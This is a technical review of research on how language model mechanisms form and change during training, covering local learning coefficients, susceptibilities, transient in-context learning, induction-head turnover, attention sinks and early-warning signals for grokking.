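A single LLC for a whole network can show that something has changed but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measurement in two ways. A weight-refined LLC lets the sampler move only one component's weights. A data-refined LLC measures the loss on chosen data, such as code, instead of on the training distribution.

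They applied both to the 3-million-parameter language model. The heads' weight-refined curves looked similar early in training and then separated. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divided the curves into groups that matched the heads' types, which the team had determined independently from attention patterns and ablations. The types were previous-token heads, induction heads, a head that attends to the current token, and "multigram heads". A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps between them, and removing a multigram head mainly makes the model worse at predicting such sequences.

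In the second layer, heads with a low LLC tended to follow simple rules such as induction, while heads with a high LLC had memorized more multigrams. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a component. The test is small, with only 16 heads in the main model. The team also needed the whole LLC curve, because they could not confidently cluster the heads from the final values alone.

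The two induction heads ended training with nearly equal weight-refined coefficients, but when the researchers measured the loss on code, one head had a much higher coefficient than the other. They predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. Ablations supported this, because removing the head did the most damage in passages with punctuation and special characters.

### The multigram circuit

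Most usefully, the method revealed a circuit that nobody had described before. A one-layer transformer can predict only simple multigrams, so Wang and colleagues used text generated by one as the data for a refined LLC. This LLC measured how much information about simple multigrams each head in the two-layer model encoded.

Around LM3, these coefficients began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads. This was surprising because ablations suggested that the heads worked on multigrams throughout training. The team proposed that the heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to supply information to the second layer's multigram heads, which could then learn more complicated multigrams.

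One of these second-layer heads helps match closing brackets to opening ones. To test the hypothesis on this head, they replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, only where the bracket head reads it. On nested brackets, this began to increase the loss at about the time the hypothesis predicted. On brackets without nesting, which should not need the extra information, it had little effect by the end of training. K-composition scores between the two groups of heads also rose during LM4.

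In this case the team used the LLC to notice a change, then used ordinary interpretability methods to identify it. The evidence covers one capability in one small model, and the researchers describe which heads cooperate in more detail than what those heads compute.

### Developmental interpretability and susceptibilities

Wang and colleagues use the term developmental interpretability for their approach, which combines refined LLCs with the study of networks throughout training. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) applies the term more broadly, to any study of how a model's mechanisms form, change and stabilize. He argues that developers could eventually watch for precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it appears. Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations within mechanistic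 interpretability.

The next step in the narrower programme was to measure how each head relates to each individual prediction. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with susceptibilities, a term borrowed from statistical physics. To estimate one, a researcher perturbs a head's weights as in LLC sampling and records how much each perturbation changes the overall loss and the loss on one token in one context. The susceptibility is negative if perturbations that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on that token by even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

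A susceptibility is also approximately the rate at which a head's refined LLC would change if the token became slightly more common in that context, so it connects the geometry of the loss to particular patterns in the data.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the small language model on many tokens and looked for the main patterns in how they varied together. In each layer, the second most important pattern distinguished the heads known to belong to the induction circuit, along with the current-token head. This happened in all four seeds, although different heads carried out induction in each.

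*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used these measurements to visualize training. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The paper plotted the tokens with UMAP, an algorithm biologists use to map gene activity in developing embryos. UMAP places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. The tokens formed a long, thin shape because they varied mostly in whether heads in general promoted or suppressed them. This direction accounted for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training.

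The induction circuit appeared in the pictures as a thickening of this shape. Tokens that complete a repeated pair were mixed with the others at step 9,000 and had separated from them by step 17,500. The underlying susceptibilities started to change earlier, at around step 2,000, about when the K-composition scores did. The change was slow at first and became rapid shortly before step 10,000. Most of the increase in the heads' prefix-matching scores came after step 8,500, so the slow phase could have given thousands of steps of warning. However, the researchers identified it by looking back at the whole curve for a pattern they already knew.

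They also noticed an unexpected structure. Spaces that followed other spaces separated from the rest to form a "spacing fin", in which tokens further out tended to follow longer runs of spaces. This suggests that the model learned to count spaces. The team has not explained the mechanism and warns that the fin probably depends on their tokenizer, which often treats a space as a separate token. UMAP can distort distances, but they checked that it had not created the main features.

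*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) estimates an LLC in reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that researchers have applied the LLC and susceptibilities to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model.

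### A comparison with a known circuit in Pythia

In their own preprint, Ji and colleagues test whether this geometry agrees with the results of interventions in a larger model. The model, a one-billion-parameter Pythia, has to close nested brackets correctly. They identified a circuit of 26 components using ablations and related methods, without measuring geometry. They then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints.

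At the end of training, LLC estimates and ablation ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified a circuit.

The results over time were less encouraging. Ji and colleagues measured the Fisher trace, which indicates how sensitive the model's predictions are, on average, to a component's weights. Changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced that component's removal effect with the median across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore reflected a trend that all the components shared.

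A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. It followed changes in the ablation effect fairly well in the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all in the 26 inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components growing stronger along directions the data already constrain, which increases their influence without changing the count. If this holds for other circuits, an LLC could detect a component as it forms but miss much of its later growth. The evidence so far comes from one model and one artificial task.

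### Sampling settings and checkpoints that are not minima

LLC estimates depend on the step size, the strength of the restoring force and the value of nβ. Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways sampling can fail: the estimates can explode, the chains can be too short to settle, or a weak restoring force can let the chains escape to a different solution with a lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training may fail at earlier checkpoints. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that the sampler needed tuning to stay numerically stable.

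One reply is that stage detection needs only the order of the estimates to be right. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that any value for a transformer is accurate, but they believe the order of two heads' estimates is usually correct. Researchers can also test samplers on networks whose true coefficient is known. *From Global to Local* (2025) did this for deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters and found that samplers with adaptive step sizes were the most accurate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this type on transformers. But linear networks are much simpler than transformers, so a sampler that passes this test could still fail on a language model.

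Ji and colleagues found a more serious problem in Pythia. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the checkpoint. When they made the restoring force strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected the force rather than the loss. They therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions barely changed. There, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the correction for higher-order effects was about 0.03%. The count of constrained directions also kept growing as they raised the equivalent of nβ, because the curvatures ranged from large to small without a gap. There may therefore be no single value to estimate at this scale.

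The wide-ranging sampler's estimates still tracked the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was (0.46), which none of the measurements close to the checkpoint did. An estimate can apparently be a useful signal of development even if it isn't an accurate LLC, but then the theory no longer explains why it works.

The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. The sampler could move downhill, and if the average loss fell below the checkpoint's, the estimate would be negative. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough restoring force, but they have no theoretical explanation for this. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the restoring force ad hoc and proposes a different measure of volume,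 which replaces the loss with the difference between the changed network's predictions and the checkpoint's. This difference is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum. Ji and colleagues measured changes from the checkpoint's predictions for the same reason.

### Cost and hindsight

Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on one high-end GPU. By using fewer chains, Hoogland and colleagues reduced this to about two hours on Google's TPU chips for each additional run. They found that the compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, the faster version would take about 4,600 TPU hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model with as many checkpoints. This crude extrapolation suggests that the method would be practical at selected checkpoints but not at every step.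 Refined LLCs and susceptibilities take more compute because they require separate measurements for each component.

Even with a faster estimator, the stages would still have to be identified from complete curves. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed their curves using checkpoints from both before and after each boundary. A curve that has just flattened might be entering a plateau or only fluctuating, and estimates are especially noisy late in training. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve has to be. Once someone has fixed these choices, a program can find the stages without further judgement, but it still needs the later part of the curve.

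Tracking the local learning coefficient (LLC) during training might give early warning of induction heads. In the language model, the LLC switched from falling to rising at about step 8,500, and the induction heads formed over the next 8,500 steps. A monitor that detected this change within 1,000 steps could have given a warning before most of the improvement in in-context learning. It would not have identified which capability was about to form, and the LLC studies did not measure how often the LLC starts rising without a new capability following.

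## Whether components persist once formed (2023–2026)

An induction head detected 1% of the way through training is a guide to the finished model only if later training preserves the head, or at least the capability that depends on it. For several years, researchers mostly assumed that later training would do so.

### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by running Chan's experiment with handwritten characters for much longer. The network can label the ninth character in a sequence either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from training. Chan's team had stopped after 500,000 steps, while copying was still improving. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps.

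The networks learned to copy and then gradually lost the ability, while their memorization slowly improved. Copying would still have worked on every training sequence, because the ninth character always appeared among the first eight. The training loss fell throughout, so an engineer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that the networks had stopped copying.

Copying faded at every depth the team tried, and also when they replaced the images with token embeddings from a family of language models. It faded more slowly when there were more characters to memorize. Making some characters much more common than others, in the proportions typical of natural language, delayed the peak considerably. Text has both properties, which might explain why nobody had reported the effect in large language models. But the team trained no language models and ran only two seeds per setting.

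The most reliable remedy was L2 regularization, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. At moderate strengths, it prevented the decline throughout the team's training runs. The decline resembles grokking in reverse. Varma's efficiency theory is consistent with both if copying needs smaller weights than memorizing, because a weight penalty would then favour copying. The penalty also helped when applied only to the MLPs or only to the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Earlier research suggests that MLPs store much of what a network memorizes.

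Singh and colleagues suspected that copying and memorizing compete for space in the residual stream. Wider networks, which have more of this space, did lose copying more slowly. When the data allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently improved memorizing but not copying, so the slower loss in wide networks probably came from reduced competition. This does not explain why copying appears at all if training eventually leads to a different strategy.

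### Strategies that cooperate and compete

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked for the answer inside a smaller network, using the same two-layer design and three-character task as in their clamping experiments.

They first found that the finished network relies on the context as well as memory. Suppose training always gives character X the label 24 and character Y the label 25. In one test, the team swapped the two labels in the context and asked for X's label. A network that copies from the context would answer 25, while one that relies on memory would answer 24. The network mostly copied early in training and relied on memory at the end. In another test, the right label was in the context but next to the wrong character, and the finished network chose it 98.7% of the time. When the right label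 was missing from the context, the network did barely better than chance. It had therefore learned to use its memory only to choose among the labels in the context, a hybrid strategy the team calls context-constrained in-weights learning.

Copying and the hybrid strategy use much the same second layer. Copying relies on previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. As the hybrid replaced copying, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, while the second layer hardly changed. To confirm this, the team gave earlier checkpoints the second layer of the finished network. Each checkpoint after the initial plateau kept its original strategy, even if that was copying. When the team instead froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, further training no longer changed the network's strategy.

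The shared second layer explains why copying appears at all. A new network trained on data that only copying could solve got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned to copy quickly when the team gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training with the hybrid strategy. That layer had once been part of a copying circuit, so the team repeated the test with a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid. Its second layer also helped, but only if taken from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that it was too undeveloped, and afterwards it had probably become too specialized. The hybrid also blocked copying once it had fully formed. Networks that reached this point and then trained on the ordinary data never learned to copy.

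The researchers borrowed the word "coopetition" from game theory for this mixture of help and rivalry, and built a small mathematical model of it. With single numbers in place of their vectors, and a target of 1 for every product, the loss is

loss = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

The numbers b and c represent the shared second layer, a the first-layer attention that copying needs, and d the first-layer attention that the hybrid needs. The constant μ puts copying at a small permanent disadvantage, and α penalizes having both kinds of first-layer attention. With μ = α = 0.1 and the shared parts already learned (b = c = 1), the possible states are:

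| State | a | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Copying only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the full model, d is a much longer vector than a and takes longer to learn, so copying develops first and removes most of the loss. Increasing d would still lower the loss, so d keeps growing. As it grows, the penalty pushes a towards zero and copying disappears. If μ were zero, copying alone would bring the loss to zero, and nothing would make the hybrid grow.

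This suggested that copying might last if the matching character in the context were an identical drawing. In the original task, it was usually a different drawing of the same character, so copying had to work despite variation that the fixed labels did not have. When the team used identical drawings, copying persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer networks from the 2023 study, although copying fades slowly in those anyway. A repeated token in text is always identical to the earlier one, which might help induction persist in language models, but the experiment doesn't test this.

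### Stable algorithms in public models

In language models with public checkpoints, the pattern is closer to the opposite. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits across 154 checkpoints of each of several Pythia models, which had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At every checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted all the other connections.

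One of the four tasks was indirect object identification. A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Name-mover heads attend to the right name and copy it, and in Pythia, copy-suppression heads help by making the repeated name less likely. Another task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, help with this task.

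Once a model began to learn a task, it rarely got worse at it. Some individual heads, though, performed their function more weakly later in training or stopped performing it. For example, the total successor behaviour in the circuit declined while performance on the year task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the function, each with a greater effect. In the name task, they concluded that the algorithm stayed the same even when different heads carried it out, and that circuits were more stable in larger models. The number of connections in a circuit could still vary considerably.

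"The same algorithm" is a fairly loose standard. It means that the same types of head play the same roles, so a change in how a head performs its role might not count as a different algorithm. A circuit that preserves 80% of performance can also leave out mechanisms that contribute to the remaining 20%.

Performance can also dip before an algorithm is complete. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a preprint, reports that the 160-million-parameter Pythia model chose the wrong name more often than chance for part of training, then recovered. The model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so its language modelling did not get worse overall. A model that has learned to copy names but not yet to suppress the repeated one would make this mistake. If that is what happened, the dip was a stage in building the circuit, and someone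 who saw only those checkpoints might have concluded that the model was losing an ability.

### Early induction heads and final ones

Tigges and colleagues mainly followed the circuits for particular tasks. In the single-author preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) asked whether the induction heads present early in training are the same ones a model ends with. Xu examined up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

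The prompts contained a random token pair AB and, later, another A. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as much as uniform attention would. He applied this test to every head at every checkpoint, instead of following only the heads that passed at the last checkpoint.

Two measures compare an early set of heads with the final one. Recall is the share of the final heads that were already in the early set. Jaccard overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose heads 1 to 5 pass the test early, and heads 1, 2 and 6 pass at the end. Recall is 2/3, because two of the three final heads passed early. Jaccard overlap is 2/6, because its denominator also includes the early heads that later dropped out (3, 4 and 5).

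| Model | Total tokens | Final induction heads | Two-thirds recall | Full recall | Overlap of first and final sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 3 | 6 billion (2%) | 80 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 3 | 10 billion (0.3%) | 3,048 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 4 | 41 billion (0.8%) | 1,677 billion | 0.29 |

The percentages make these results sound more precise than they are, because each final set has only three or four heads. Two-thirds recall means two heads out of three. Recall can't be exactly two-thirds with four heads, and Xu seems to have counted two of the four heads in OLMoE's final set as reaching it.

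Different histories can also produce similar overlaps. In Pythia, as in the worked example, three early heads dropped out and one new head joined. In OLMo, no head dropped out, and the overlap was low only because some of the final heads appeared late. One of its three final heads was present at 2 billion tokens and two at 10 billion, so starting from the later checkpoint would double its overlap to 0.67.

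The clearest turnover was in OLMoE. Its two strongest early induction heads attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as much as uniform attention would, but by the end of training these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. Some variation after formation is normal. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the induction score rose steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000 and then fluctuated slightly. Such fluctuations could move a head across a threshold, but they are too small to explain the drops in OLMoE.

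Xu had only one training run of each model, so the particular heads that dropped out are probably specific to those runs. The overlap stayed low, between 0.2 and 0.5, when he varied the threshold for counting a head as an induction head from 30 to 100 times uniform attention.

### What became of the heads that dropped out

Xu tested whether these heads had stopped helping with induction by zeroing their outputs and measuring how often the model still predicted B after the second A.

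All three heads that dropped out of Pythia's circuit had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token. Removing them soon after they formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training changed it by +0.3 points, no more than removing random heads from the same layers, which confirms that they were no longer part of the circuit.

OLMoE's two strongest dropouts had instead become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its own earlier copy. One of them no longer passed the test for induction, but removing it from the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Another OLMoE dropout had become an attention sink, and removing it had almost no effect. The effect of removing a head therefore depended more on its new role than on the type of model, although only OLMoE had dropouts that became duplicate-token heads.

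Xu proposes that these heads switched to a different step of induction within the same circuit, finding the earlier copy of a token. The standard induction circuit does not include this step, but the second mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2 starts with it, and OLMoE may use something similar. Evidence for Xu's explanation comes from a head that had never passed the induction test but attended to duplicate tokens throughout training. Removing it from the finished model reduced performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Screening for the induction attention pattern can therefore miss heads that induction depends on.

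Xu's ablations cast doubt on his conclusion that the induction capability is stable and only the heads change. Removing the early heads lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in both Pythia and OLMoE, so both must have scored above 10% at that stage. By the end of training, accuracy on the same prompts was only about 4–5%. The models may have learned that a single repeated token in otherwise unrelated text is weak evidence of a repeated pattern, in which case they might still copy well from longer repetitions. But this test doesn't show that the capability stayed the same. With accuracy so low, a single random ablation could shift the result by several points, so Xu compared each effect with four to eight random ablations.

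### Attention sinks form separately

In all three models, no head that became an attention sink stopped being one at a later checkpoint, at any threshold Xu tried. Between the first checkpoint with any sinks and the end of training, the number of sinks rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. With so few checkpoints, Xu could have missed a head that briefly stopped being a sink.

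Sinks also became common long after induction heads formed:

| Model | At least three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 419 billion |

In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% at the 117-billion-token checkpoint to 70% at the next, at 264 billion tokens. In the other two models it rose gradually. The models differ in several ways, so we can't tell from three runs what makes the change sudden. In each model, sinks appeared first in the middle or later layers, and none formed in the first two layers at any checkpoint.

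In OLMo, the largest reorganization of attention was the spread of sinks, which happened after induction heads had already formed. A monitor that responds to any large change in attention could easily flag this as a new capability, so monitors need to measure what heads attend to as well as how much their attention has changed.

### A grammatical circuit that keeps moving

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) gives the most detailed account of a circuit that changes while behaviour stays nearly the same. It covers subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B and in ten seeds of Pythia 410M. The model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The guard near the doctors", and "are" to "is" after "The guards near the doctors". It scores a point only if it gets both right.

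The models learned this within about 2,000 of their 143,000 training steps, and their performance declined slightly afterward. Pythia 1B scored 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Over the same period, the median for the ten smaller models fell from 96.9% to 91.7%.

To find the heads responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the gap in log probability between the right verb and the wrong one. In the finished Pythia 1B this gap averaged 3.48. Replacing one head's output with its average reduced the gap to 1.15, so the head was 67% necessary ((3.48 − 1.15)/3.48). They then replaced the head's output with its output on the matching sentence, whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. This changed the gap to −1.25. A complete reversal would have brought it to −3.48, so the head was 68% sufficient ((3.48 + 1.25)/6.96).

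They scored each head by the lower of the two percentages. Only three heads in Pythia 1B mattered much, and their importance shifted during training:

| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | Under 4% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller models between step 2,000 and the end of training, and none kept the same top three heads. Two of the six had loss spikes, which are sudden setbacks in training. Excluding those two models, the leading head changed in four of eight.

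The MLP neurons were more stable than the heads. For each checkpoint, the team estimated how many neurons at the subject's position were needed to reach 50% necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia 1B, the number fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 31 by the end of training. Of those 21 neurons, 18 were among the final 31. As the leading head changed, these neurons, which detect plural subjects, began to pass that information to the verb through the new head.

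Loss spikes could change even which neurons handled agreement. One of the affected models did not get worse at agreement, but its final set contained none of the 12 neurons identified at step 50,000. The other did get worse and had to relearn agreement, and its final set contained only one of the 35 earlier neurons. A loss spike is therefore a good reason to look for a circuit again, even if the model still passes its behavioural tests.

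The continued rerouting contrasts with what Kendiukhov describes in his review of how models learn new facts. The circuit for a new fact changes rapidly at first, then settles into a stable structure that further training makes more efficient. The studies he reviews added facts to already trained models, whose existing circuits may guide the new ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early agreement circuit provides a scaffold for the smaller one that replaces it, but they have not tested this and don't know why the leading heads change. Their study covers only one grammatical rule in English.

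### Tracking functions, algorithms and heads

To find out whether a capability persists, developers should track it across the whole model, which they can do by retesting every head at each checkpoint and checking the results against the model's behaviour. A monitor that followed only Pythia 1B's first leading head for verb agreement would have recorded a fall from 49% to 4%, even though the model could still make verbs agree. Retesting every head would have detected the head that replaced it.

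*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), a preprint, reports that the in-context learning score declined in all its models because predictions early in the text improved more than later ones. The score can fall this way without any loss of induction heads, so researchers need to check the heads directly before concluding that they have disappeared.

When several strategies give the same answers on ordinary data, developers need to know which one a network is using. Copying and the hybrid strategy in Singh's networks both solved the training task, and only a test with swapped labels showed which one the networks were using. Designing such a test requires some idea of the alternatives. Tracking the second-layer heads would not have been enough to distinguish the two strategies, because those heads remained after the change and became part of the hybrid.

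The identity of individual heads matters most to someone who wants to edit or remove them. A list from an early checkpoint is a poor guide for this, since it may include heads that will become inert and omit ones that will take over. Turnover matters less for early warning, because an induction head's appearance can correctly indicate that the model is about to start copying even if the head disappears after 100 billion tokens.

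## Early warning signals for grokking (2023–2026)

Retesting every attention head at each checkpoint works only for functions that researchers can already describe. Researchers often test more general signals on grokking, because its long plateau leaves plenty of time for a signal to appear before the model generalizes.

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before It Happens* (2023), Pascal Notsawo and colleagues proposed one of the first early warning signals, which uses only the learning curve. They reported that certain oscillations in the first few epochs indicate that a network will grok if it trains for much longer. They detect these oscillations by applying a Fourier transform to the curve and measuring the strength of its low frequencies. This adds almost no computation, since engineers record the loss anyway. They wanted to find training settings that lead to grokking without running each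 one to the end, so the method predicts whether a network will grok but not when.

### Separation between classes

A network that classifies well usually gives similar internal representations to inputs that have the same answer. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, a single-author preprint, turns this into an alarm. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) uses the representations of held-out inputs just before the network's final layer, grouped by correct answer:

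ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance from an example to its own class centre)

If these two averages are 4 and 8 at step 3,000, the ILDR is 0.5. If the centres then move apart and the classes tighten, so that the averages become 6 and 4, the ILDR rises to 1.5. This would trigger the alarm, because the ratio is three times its value at step 3,000 and the threshold is 2.5 times.

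Golwala trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 with eight seeds. The ILDR alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%, with a mean lead of 950 steps in runs that took 4,200 to 5,900 steps. In all eight runs, the total size of the weights, another proposed signal, crossed its threshold only after grokking. Measuring the ILDR every 100 steps added 41% to the training time, and doing so every 500 steps added 8%.

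Much of this lead comes from waiting for 95% accuracy. In five further runs by Golwala, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing, so the network was already visibly generalizing. Computing the ILDR also requires the correct answers for the held-out inputs, and anyone who has those can test the network directly. An alarm set at 5% accuracy might have given nearly the same warning with much less computation, but Golwala did not make this comparison.

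The alarm also gave no advance warning when grokking came early. In single runs, it came 3,400 steps before grokking when the network trained on 20% of the table, 500 steps after with 40%, and at the same step with 50%. The last two networks grokked at about step 3,000, when the rule's baseline is measured, so the rule works only if someone already expects the network to generalize later than that. The longest lead, 14,800 of 20,200 steps, came from one run on combining permutations, in which the size of the weights also gave 12,600 steps of warning.

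### Whether the order of updates matters

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint separate from the one on head turnover, measures how much the order of two training batches affects a network's weights. If the loss had the same slope everywhere, the order would make no difference. Starting from the same weights each time, the method updates the network on batch A and then B, and on B and then A. The "defect" is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the product of the sizes of the first step on A and the first step on B. Like the LLC, it describes the shape of the loss landscape and can be computed without knowing the algorithm the network learns.

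A case with one weight w shows what the defect responds to. Suppose batch A has a loss of ½(w − 1)², batch B has a loss of ½(w − 1.1)², and the learning rate is 0.1:

| Starting weight | After A, then B | After B, then A | Distance | Product of step sizes | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.1 × 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.02 | 5 |

The curvature is 1 everywhere, and the order of the batches matters equally in both rows. The defect is 55 times larger in the second row only because the steps are smaller near the minima. Xu interprets a rising defect as growing curvature, but the defect can also rise because gradients shrink, as they normally do when a network finishes memorizing its training data.

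Xu tested the defect on two tasks. In SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million parameters translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In the Dyck task, a transformer with about 150,000 parameters is trained on only 50 strings of parentheses to report the nesting depth at each position. The alarm goes off at the first measurement where the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

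In one SCAN run (seed 42, learning rate 0.0001), the alarm was triggered at step 700. The run grokked at step 6,500 if grokking is defined as test accuracy of at least 98% for three consecutive evaluations, so the lead was 5,800 steps, or 89% of the time to grokking. Elsewhere in the preprint, Xu dates grokking from the first evaluation with at least 95% accuracy. By that definition, the run grokked at step 3,000 and the lead was 2,300 steps. For one Dyck run, the same change of definition reduces the lead from 2,700 steps to 400.

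By the stricter definition, the alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 Dyck runs that did. The leads ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps. Each measurement takes four forward and backward passes, and Xu uses the median of five measurements, so measuring every 100 steps would add roughly a fifth to training compute.

These leads are less impressive when compared with a simple timer. A timer set to go off at step 1,000 of every run would have preceded grokking in all 27 runs, including the one that the defect missed. In 9 of the 11 SCAN runs where the defect raised an alarm, the timer would have gone off at least as early. The time of the defect's alarm is also a poor guide to when grokking will happen. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

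Xu fits the SCAN leads to a power law:

lead time = 0.149 × (time to grokking)^1.18

The law fits closely partly because the alarm always came by step 3,000, so in slow runs the lead is almost the whole time to grokking. Calculating the lead from the law requires the grokking time, which is what a forecaster wants to predict. The law also can't hold for long runs. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

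Xu also tried to change when grokking happens by changing the defect. On Dyck, a single push that increased the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, the same kind of push prevented grokking within the training budget, while repeated small amounts of noise led to grokking at about step 8,500. Xu calls this 32% faster than the fastest unmodified run, but that run grokked at about step 9,500, which makes the difference 11%. Increasing the defect had no effect in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic. Suppressing updates outside the directions the network had already learned delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. But this removes most of the ways the network can change, so it would probably slow learning regardless of what the defect measures.

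### Representation and readout

In the preprint *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) ask which part of a network holds back generalization. They divide the network into an encoder, which turns the input into a representation, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns the representation into an answer. Test accuracy can stay low because the representation is poor or because the readout uses a good representation badly.

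To tell these apart, they freeze the encoder and train a new readout, called a linear probe. If the probe is much more accurate than the network, the problem is in the network's own readout. They also randomly project the representations into fewer dimensions and find the smallest number in which a straight boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. This number is called the critical dimension, and a lower value means the classes are easier to separate.

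The team trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers on modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity, with three seeds each. The critical dimension fell gradually during the plateau. On test data, 5% to 50% of its total fall came before test accuracy started to rise, depending on the task and network. Meanwhile, updates to the readout were biased towards the training examples over the test examples, and this bias was much smaller in comparison runs whose settings removed the grokking pattern.

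This supports Barak's conclusion that networks make hidden progress during a plateau, and extends the evidence to measures that don't use the task's solution. But Chou and colleagues offer the measures as diagnostics and don't define an alarm with a threshold and a lead time. A gradual decline has no obvious point at which to raise an alarm, particularly if only 5% of it comes before test accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues also list estimating the measures with less compute as future work.

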